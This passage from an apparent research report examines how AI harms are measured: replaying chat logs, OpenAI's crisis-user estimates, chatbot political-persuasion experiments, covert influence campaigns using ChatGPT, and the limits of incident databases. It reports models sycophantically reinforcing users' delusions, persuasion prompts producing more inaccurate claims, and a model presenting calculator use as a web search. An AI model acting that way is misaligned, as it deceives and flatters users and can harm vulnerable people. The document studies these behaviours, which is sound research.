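The ratings allow a rough check on the last explanation. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If it rose only because some complaints disappeared, about 10 in every 100 rated conversations must have disappeared. That would raise the share of every other kind of conversation by only about a tenth, which seems too little to explain a sharp increase. But the mix of conversations that people praised could also have changed.

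### How to separate the model from its users

The cleanest way to isolate a new version's effect is an A/B test that randomly assigns users to the old or new version and measures harm as well as approval. But both versions have to be in use during the test, so it is too late to run one for May 2025.

A provider can replay old conversations at any time if it has kept them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, deletes the reply and has another model write a new one. A provider can see the effect of the model by running different models on the same conversations, and the effect of what users bring to it by running one model on different conversations.

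Suppose that distortion appears in 2% of April's conversations with an old model and 4% of September's with a new one. Researchers then replay each month's conversations with the other model, and find a rate of 2.2% for April's with the new model and 3.6% for September's with the old one. The rate is about 80% higher for September's conversations than for April's with either model, but switching to the new model raises it by only about 10% on either set. Most of the increase would therefore have come from a change in the conversations.

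In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to test whether replaying could forecast misbehavior. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned a model using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was off probably mainly because the replay did not reproduce the real product closely enough.

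Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this variation, and the largest changes in rates came with new models. Still, rates can rise or fall even when the provider hasn't replaced the model, which is another reason for caution about the rise in the Claude data.

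Replaying is less suited to delusions that build up over a long conversation, because it generates only one new reply. A user may write a deluded fiftieth message partly because the old model agreed with the previous 49. If researchers give that message to a new model, they treat the old model's influence as something the user brought. (Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but these were preliminary experiments on forecasting misbehavior in general.)

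Anthropic has used a similar method to compare versions of Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then had newer models continue conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In the relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This is evidence that the models differ, but the conversations were deliberately hard, so the improvement in ordinary use could be larger or smaller. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on examples meant to reduce sycophancy, but could not say how much they had helped because so much else had changed between the models.

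### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people, and some people would be in both groups.

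These figures can't be directly compared with Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI counts users while Sharma and colleagues count conversations. The choice of unit changes the rate. In OpenAI's data, signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users but in only 0.01% of messages. OpenAI also counts people who show signs of a crisis regardless of how ChatGPT responds. Someone with delusions whom ChatGPT directs to a doctor is included in OpenAI's figure, but would not count as reality distortion in Anthropic's.

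OpenAI therefore measured how often ChatGPT faces a risky situation and separately estimated how often it responds badly. The company reported large improvements after it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. The last column below shows the fall in the failure rate on hard automated tests. For example, the pass rate for psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.

| Concern | Weekly users with signs of it | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Fall in failures on hard tests |
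|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 80% | 94% |

The columns differ partly because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. In a third comparison, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time about which responses were undesirable.

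All three measures favor the new model, so it probably did respond better. But the fall in bad answers in real use is not due to the model alone, because OpenAI changed other parts of the AI system too. It attributes the improvement on suicide and self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model, and it had begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good response and did not measure whether fewer people came to harm. A 65% fall in bad answers would prevent much less harm if most people in crisis ignore a bad answer than if most act on it.

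The company warns that its estimates may change and that later ones may not be comparable. Like Sharma and colleagues, it is looking for rare events, and it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

### What logs leave out

Even a perfectly classified log would leave out most of a user's life. Someone who sends an angry message that Claude drafted might lose a good friend or leave an abusive partner, and the log might look the same in both cases. Sharma and colleagues also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person from a first odd idea to a fixed belief weeks later. Logs don't show what would have happened without Claude, either. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, but it could not tell whom they would otherwise have asked, or whether that advice would have been better.

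Claude can also harm people who don't use it. When it tells a user that their partner is "narcissistic", the partner may lose the relationship because of a conversation they never saw, and the log contains only the user's side of the story.

A provider's logs also exclude conversations with other providers' models. In one group of severe cases, Claude users who believed they had a cosmic identity often cited other chatbots' answers as further evidence. Anthropic's logs would include only the conversations with Claude, so Anthropic couldn't use them to determine how much each chatbot had contributed to the belief. People can also download openly released models and run them on their own computers, and the developer may never receive a log. If a provider made its chatbot stricter and deluded users switched to one of these models, the provider's figures would improve even if the total harm stayed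 the same.

Monitoring may not cover all of a provider's traffic. Sharma and colleagues studied only Claude's consumer service. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats and products that other companies built on OpenAI's models.

### Giving outsiders access

The companies that hold the logs also decide what to measure and publish. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that companies could address this by publishing summary statistics on how people use AI in sensitive areas such as health care, and by letting researchers study chat logs through technical safeguards such as differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person.

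In August 2026, Anthropic reported that outside groups had used its privacy-preserving tool to study their own questions, each with about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block findings for being inconvenient. This gives outsiders a way to check Anthropic's claims about Claude, but they would need similar access at other companies to compare providers.

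Researchers can also use public chats to estimate how often models misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with recent OpenAI models. On average, the rates of misbehavior were within about a factor of three of those in OpenAI's private data. Anyone can use this method to compare models from different companies on the same conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll did with 15 models from four companies. But the WildChat data are poorly suited to studying long conversations about delusions. About two-thirds of the conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and people knew that their chats would become public, which may have discouraged sensitive ones. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check newer public collections, made with users' consent, against their own private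 logs.

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that studies technology's effects on society, reported in 2026 that almost every researcher it asked about AI's psychological and social effects had lacked data. It plans to propose an independent infrastructure for sharing such data. Users can also donate their own chat logs, as participants in Moore and colleagues' study did, and these could cover several companies' chatbots.

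Even with more access to logs, researchers could not see what people did after they closed the chat. Anthropic has proposed interviewing users after they receive guidance from Claude, which could reveal some of this. Interviews are likely to be better at identifying messages people regret sending than delusions, since people who have adopted a false belief may not know that anything went wrong.

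## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Randomized experiments like those on sycophancy can show what people would have believed if they had never talked to a chatbot, which chat logs can't. Some of the largest are about politics, where people fear that persuasive chatbots could shift public opinion or swing elections.

### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on UK adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with statements about a political issue. They then talked for two to ten turns with a model told to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments covered 707 issues and more than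 91,000 persuasive conversations.

On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position, compared with the control group. Among people who disagreed at the start, the average was 15.2 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

The models clearly differed in how persuasive they were. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5, xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1, and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 by 8.6. (The March version is probably the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its sycophantic update.) The researchers believe that the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from post-training. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add only 1.6 points. A tester therefore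 can't infer how persuasive a new version is from its size or from an older version's score.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used random assignment to compare ways of making a model more persuasive. The most effective of eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that this would allow tailored manipulation.

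Another method generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers also used AI to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, after confirming on a sample that its ratings largely matched professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive combinations of model and prompt tended to be less accurate. With the prompt about facts and evidence, 62% of claims by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with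 16% on average.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade more people. The number of claims best predicted persuasion. Accuracy may have been lower because a model that makes 25 claims in one conversation runs out of well-supported ones.

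Opinions about candidates might be harder to change than opinions about issues. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the top two candidates. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Although the conversations lasted only three to five rounds, the researchers found larger effects than those usually reported for political advertising. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

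Facts and evidence again persuaded people more than talk of a candidate's personality. According to Nature Asia (2025), the models in all three countries made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-wing candidate. A single accuracy score for each model would not show this difference, so testers need to score accuracy separately for each side.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that compared AI with skilled human persuaders, and analyzes 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The six AI models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a topic unrelated to politics.

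The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without the limit, its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

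That limit changed the system around the models rather than the models themselves, and it reduced their persuasive effect by about 4 points. A test in unrestricted chat might therefore greatly overstate how persuasive a model would be in a campaign that uses AI to exchange short text messages with voters.

AI also did better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to Claude gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which success at changing opinions was not correlated with success at changing behavior, and conversations packed with information were less effective at producing political action.

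These experiments are among the best evidence on the first of the report's three questions, whether a model has a harmful trait. A developer could run one before release, and EU guidance on the most capable models lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. But the researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the results show what a campaign could do with a model but don't measure how often the model pushes ordinary users toward a political view.

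### From one conversation to an electorate

An effect on people who talk to a chatbot is not an effect on the whole electorate. Suppose that a campaign's chatbot raises support for a candidate by 3 percentage points among the people who talk to it. It reaches 5% of voters, all of whom talk to it, and half of the effect lasts until election day. Support across the electorate then rises by 3 × 5% × 50% = 0.075 points, or 7,500 votes out of 10 million. (If all those votes come from the main rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by 15,000.)

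The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. All the numbers are invented.

| Change in the assumptions | Calculation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 5% × 50% | 0.075 |
| The chatbot is four times as persuasive | 12 × 5% × 50% | 0.3 |
| It reaches 40% of voters | 3 × 40% × 50% | 0.6 |
| Only a fifth of those it reaches will talk to it | 3 × 1% × 50% | 0.015 |
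| Only 15% of the effect lasts | 3 × 5% × 15% | 0.0225 |
| A rival's chatbot cancels half of the effect | 3 × 5% × 50% × 50% | 0.0375 |
| The same voters would otherwise have seen an ad worth 2 points | (3 − 2) × 5% × 50% | 0.025 |

The largest result is 40 times the smallest. Persuasion experiments measure the first number in each calculation and, if researchers contact participants again, the share of the effect that lasts. The other numbers depend on the campaign, its rivals and the voters. Even the first number is easy to misread, because a 3-point rise on an agreement scale doesn't mean that 3% of people will change their vote.

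**Reach and willingness to talk.** Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that most research overlooks the first step of persuasion, which is getting voters to pay attention. Experimenters can skip that step by paying people. Participants in the 2025 UK experiments could leave after two turns without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, so the fee alone doesn't explain why they kept talking. However, they had already signed up for a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to hold long political conversations outside a survey a critical bottleneck.

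In May 2025, Chen and colleagues used data on real campaigns to estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. They nevertheless concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat, because campaigns could expand their usual methods much more easily. Campaigns have since reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters, which may make it easier to reach people.

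About half of a chatbot's effect on opinions probably lasts a month, and much less remains after several months. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the UK experiments, and 57% of Claude's remained after five weeks in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their newer experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A conversation the week before an election could therefore matter much more than one several months earlier.

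**Opposing messages.** The participants heard from one persuader at a time, but voters hear from both sides. If two campaigns use equally good chatbots on the same people, much of the effect may cancel out. Opponents can also attack the chatbot's credibility. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people are less persuaded by models they think are politically biased.

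A chatbot adds little persuasion if it replaces something equally persuasive. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, Chen and colleagues compared Claude with videos by human advocates, including real campaign ads. In the first, Claude and a three-minute video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. In the second, Claude was no more persuasive than ads of 30 to 60 seconds. If these results hold in general, a campaign would gain almost nothing by showing a voter a chatbot instead of an ad.

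This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that chatbots have larger effects than ads usually do. That may be partly because Chen and colleagues based their prompts on training materials for canvassers, which emphasize listening and building rapport. In the UK experiments, a prompt based on a similar canvassing technique did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Chen and colleagues may therefore have underestimated what a chatbot can do when it relies on facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues also tested ads and chatbots in the same experiment, while Lin and colleagues compared their results with effects other researchers had reported for ads.

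### What happened in real influence campaigns

Campaigns that use the same company's AI can reach very different numbers of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two covert campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The other was Iranian and concerned the conflict between Iran and the United States.

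In Peru, the Russian operators posed as education officials and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The operators then claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed that such articles had appeared and that one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation category 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads into public discussion, the first time it had reported disrupting an operation at that level.

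ChatGPT's persuasiveness had little to do with the campaign's reach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that the operators used ChatGPT to make some fake leaked documents and scripts, but mainly to write reports to a superior. They also ran a fake research center whose staff in Latin America, apparently unaware of the Russian connection, wrote much of its material themselves. A persuasion test on the model would have been almost no help in predicting how far the campaign would spread.

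The Iranian campaign allows a closer comparison because the same operators tried two approaches. They used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven fake journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in category 4 and the comments in category 2.

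Other campaigns drew even less attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) placed a fake Israeli think tank at the lower end of category 3. OpenAI put another Iranian operation in category 1 because its posts typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

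These ratings measure only how far a message spread, and a story can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. The Russian operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of success. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it finds among its own users.

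### How much a small shift matters

Those who think the risk is low can argue that a chatbot may persuade people in a 14-minute conversation but change almost nothing across a country if few people talk to it and most of them soon return to their old views. Campaigns have also had persuasive ads and canvassers for decades. On this view, reporting only the effect per conversation makes the danger look much greater than it is.

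A shift of 0.075 points would not change the result of most elections, but it could change a very close one. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million. A shift of 0.075 points there would have been about 4,500 votes. But in an election that close, many other things could also have changed the result, from the weather to the design of the ballot.

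A stronger reason for concern is that general-purpose chatbots may not face the main bottleneck, which is getting people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them each week, sometimes about politics. If a popular model leaned toward one side, its developer would not need to pay for anyone's attention, and the other side might not know there was anything to respond to. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that developers could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

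Repeated use could make the effect larger still. If each conversation moved a person 3 points in the same direction and half of the accumulated effect faded every four weeks, someone who had one conversation every four weeks would level off at 6 points, measured just after each conversation. Someone who had one a week would level off at about 19. This assumes that the twentieth conversation moves people as much as the first, which seems unlikely, since they would already have heard most of the arguments. The experiments don't settle how much repeated conversations add, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the main questions for future research.

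For chatbots that campaigns send to voters, the case for low risk looks stronger for now, although cheaper ways of reaching people could weaken it. There is too little evidence to be confident either way about assistants that people consult every day. Finding out would require an experiment lasting months in which people use models that differ only in political slant and aren't told to persuade.

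Election results and polls are unlikely to settle the question. A poll would need about 1.7 million respondents to have a margin of error of 0.075 percentage points. Even if researchers could detect a shift that small, any one model's marginal contribution might be small, because a campaign that lost access to it could switch to another.

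## What AI incident databases can and cannot count

Public incident databases cover AI from every company, unlike OpenAI's reports on influence campaigns. They rely mostly on news reports instead of providers' logs. In principle, anyone could look up a model in one of them and see what harm it has caused.

### Three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, depends on volunteers who submit articles, court filings and other documents. Its editors define an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask:

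1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups all documents about one event into one entry, so a lawsuit over an earlier crash does not count as a second incident. Atherton reported in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that the AIID added 148 entries between May and July 2026, ending with Incident 1618.

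The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the much larger *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automated process. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which plausibly could), and unrelated news. In mid-September 2026, AIM held about 17,000 incidents and hazards.

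Some of these are duplicates, because AIM tends to treat an article that appears more than four days after an event as a new event. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened AIM's reports for actual harm and merged them with the AIID and a third collection, AIAAIC. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 of them from AIM alone.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause, severity and other features. It collects no incidents of its own. Even people find severity hard to judge. When two experts rated the same 10 incidents for the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

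Few entries identify a model. Of the first 122 titles in Atherton's list of new incidents, 20 name a general-purpose chatbot or assistant, such as ChatGPT or Grok, and only one names a particular model, GPT-4o. The full records have a separate field for the systems involved, so they may identify more models. But Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially under the same brand name, so "ChatGPT" could mean any of several models. In many scams nobody knows which tool the criminals used, and the guide tells editors not to guess.

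### The OECD's entry on sycophancy

On April 5, 2026, AIM logged an incident titled *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks*. The AI-written summary attributes the finding to studies from MIT and Stanford. It describes chatbots "like ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini" that agree with users too much, leading to psychological harm, bad decisions and some suicides.

Here AIM counted news coverage of research. The studies appear to be Chandra and colleagues' simulation and Cheng and colleagues' experiments, neither of which tracked harm in people's ordinary use of chatbots. Yet according to the entry's explanation, which is also AI-written, this is an "incident" because chatbots have already caused psychological harm. There is other evidence for that, including the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analyzed, but the entry doesn't identify anyone who was harmed. It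 mentions suicides without giving a number, place or date.

The April 5 date is therefore a poor guide to when any harm occurred. A chart of incidents by month would show one incident in April 2026, although people had been having these conversations for years and the best-known episode, the GPT-4o update, happened a year earlier.

The entry also can't be assigned to a model because it lists three companies' products without specifying versions. A tally by product would add one incident each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even though tests have found large differences in sycophancy between model families.

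AIID editors would probably not have called this an incident. If a study reports a pattern without identifying individual cases, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file it as an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard or concern not yet tied to an event. The AIID's Incident 1569, by contrast, covers an individual case, in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt. The entry dates this to March 28, 2025. It is still an allegation, and it can't show how many similar cases there were.

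### Why slow harms rarely become incidents

Suppose AI leads a thousand firms to each hire one fewer trainee this year. No one loses a job, and an applicant who gets no reply can't know that there would have been another vacancy without AI. The harm also has no specific date. An AIID editor would have to stop at the first of the five questions, because under the guide a general trend is not an event. The payroll gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found would count as an issue at most.

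Declining trust raises the same difficulty. The AIID has a tag for harm to "epistemic integrity", meaning people's ability to know and verify things, but editors may use it only when an incident affects a particular audience, institution or process. This rule excludes a gradual loss of trust in all video, though a fake video of a candidate can qualify.

The databases therefore tend to record other kinds of harm. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and 25 concerned political influence. Only five concerned economic harms, a category that covered fuel and rent pricing, the scoring of job applicants, AI-assisted layoffs and disputes over replacing workers. Across the whole database, the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

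Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harm to workers in both databases as of August 2024. Only 57 of the AIID's 721 incidents showed AI affecting people's work, and many of those involved issues such as hiring software, shift scheduling or workplace injuries. AIM listed workers among those affected in 600 US entries since January 2023, but 35% of these were marked as future threats, compared with 25% of all AIM entries. In arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage, the share was 70%. Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed or reliable enough to guide policy on protecting workers.

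AIM still records forecasts of job losses. In September 2026, it logged a hazard after the chief executive of the Australian bank ANZ warned that AI might lead to large-scale job cuts. The entry is evidence of the chief executive's concern, but it doesn't show whether the cuts happened.

A diffuse harm is more likely to be recorded if somebody can point to a loss. One incident in Allmendinger and colleagues' data concerns changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The outlets could measure their losses and say when they began, but readers who came across less news from independent outlets could do neither.

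Company filings seldom fill the gaps in incident databases. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of companies listed with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings had warned of the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. The researchers say this is because such harms fall on everyone, so no single person can hold a company to account.

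*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI's role in it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Because a harm must pass all six filters, modest differences at each one compound into a large difference overall. If a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a slow one has a 50% chance, about 53 in 100 cases of the dramatic harm reach the database, compared with fewer than 2 in 100 of the slow one. Even if both harms were equally frequent, the dramatic one would look more than 30 times as common.

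### Why counts are not rates

Even for harms that are easy to notice, a count of incidents doesn't show how dangerous a model is, because the databases don't record how many people use it. Suppose one chatbot has 800 million users and appears in 40 entries, while another has 20 million users and appears in four. The first has ten times as many entries but a quarter as many per user.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when US users sought support from them. Matching entries in AIM rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

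Entries also differ widely in the number of harms they describe. The AIID had 12 matching entries for 2025, and a language model estimated that together they described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

For a better estimate, the researchers used OpenAI's published figures, web traffic and user numbers. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a bad response rose by about two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to 33%.

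These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's failure rates to every company's chatbots. The totals are probably too high, since OpenAI measured those rates on deliberately hard conversations. After allowing for errors in their estimates, the researchers found a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. Still, the exercise shows how a count can rise while the rate falls, and almost none of the information used to show this came from an incident database.

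Publicity also distorts counts. TIME reported that AIID incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October, but it attributed part of the rise to greater media attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, which could reverse the bias. AIM charts incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. But it can fall because journalists write more about AI company profits, even if AI does as much harm as before.

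Incident counts also depend on what interests the editors. At least 15 of the AIID's 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than 2 million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and worked backward through the local press. This preserved cases that the international press had largely missed, but Atherton cautions against using such clusters to judge how common harms are in a country.

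### Borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators face a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, many cases go unreported, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug. One of the regulators' tools, the proportional reporting ratio, works without that number. It compares the share of one drug's reports that concern a given side effect with the share for other drugs.

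The same calculation would work for AI models. Suppose a database has 200 reports on model A, of which 40 concern delusions, and 300 reports on all other models, of which 30 do:

ratio = (40 ÷ 200) ÷ (30 ÷ 300) = 20% ÷ 10% = 2

Delusions make up twice as large a share of reports for A as for the others. If A had ten times as many users and ten times as many reports of every kind, 400 of its 2,000 reports would involve delusions, and the ratio would still be 2. The ratio would also stay the same if people reported only half of A's harms, provided they were equally likely to report each kind. Differences in reach and general publicity therefore largely cancel out, which is an advantage over raw counts.

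A ratio of 2 is a reason to investigate A, for example by searching its logs or testing how it responds to people with delusions, but it doesn't show that A's users are twice as likely to become deluded. Drug regulators commonly treat a ratio of 2 as worth investigating if it is based on enough reports. Here, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many reports (4 out of 20 against 3 out of 30), the interval would run from 0.5 to 8, and the ratio would be weak evidence of a difference. Small numbers would be a common problem in the AIID, which added only 11 incidents about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks in three months.

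Publicity about one particular harm can still distort the ratio. If a lawsuit over delusions prompts 40 more people to report delusions they had while using A, the share becomes 80 out of 240 and the ratio rises to 3.3, although A is no more dangerous than before. Reports about GPT-4o would be especially prone to this because so much has been written about its sycophancy.

Reports about other harms also affect the ratio. If A attracts 200 new complaints about copyright, delusions make up only 40 out of 400 reports and the ratio drops to 1, hiding the signal. If A's developer instead fixes half of its other faults, delusions might make up 40 out of 120 reports, and the ratio would rise to 3.3 because A had become safer in other ways.

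The ratio also doesn't separate the effect of a model from the traits of its users. People who want a companion may prefer A, and they may be more vulnerable to delusions whichever chatbot they use. Because the ratio compares models with one another, it can't reveal a harm that is equally prominent in the reports on all of them. If 20% of the reports on each chatbot were about delusions, every chatbot would have a ratio of 1.

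Sorting AI incident reports by model is a more basic problem. The OECD's sycophancy entry would count as one report each for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while most other entries would not count toward any model. No ratio can be calculated for a harm that nobody reports, such as lost jobs.

### Near misses, hazards and better reports

One way to learn more is to record events in which harm almost happened. The AIID accepts these only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. It would count a bank clerk stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not a robot detecting its own dangerous movement and shutting down. This rule keeps the database from filling up with reports of safeguards that worked, but it also omits how often they were needed.

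AIM's hazard category is broader and very mixed. Entries labelled as hazards in September 2026 included a 15-year-old in Argentina who had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a school attack, leading to a police raid, and a debate over whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin. Hazards made up more than a third of AIM's entries when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Because the category is so mixed, the total number of hazards is a poor measure of how close anyone came to harm.

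Other proposals would make each report more informative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need to find causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes how better reporting could help developers prevent repeated failures and test safeguards, and help insurers estimate risks. The EU already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but these reports go to regulators rather than the public. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which could make AIM less dependent on the news.

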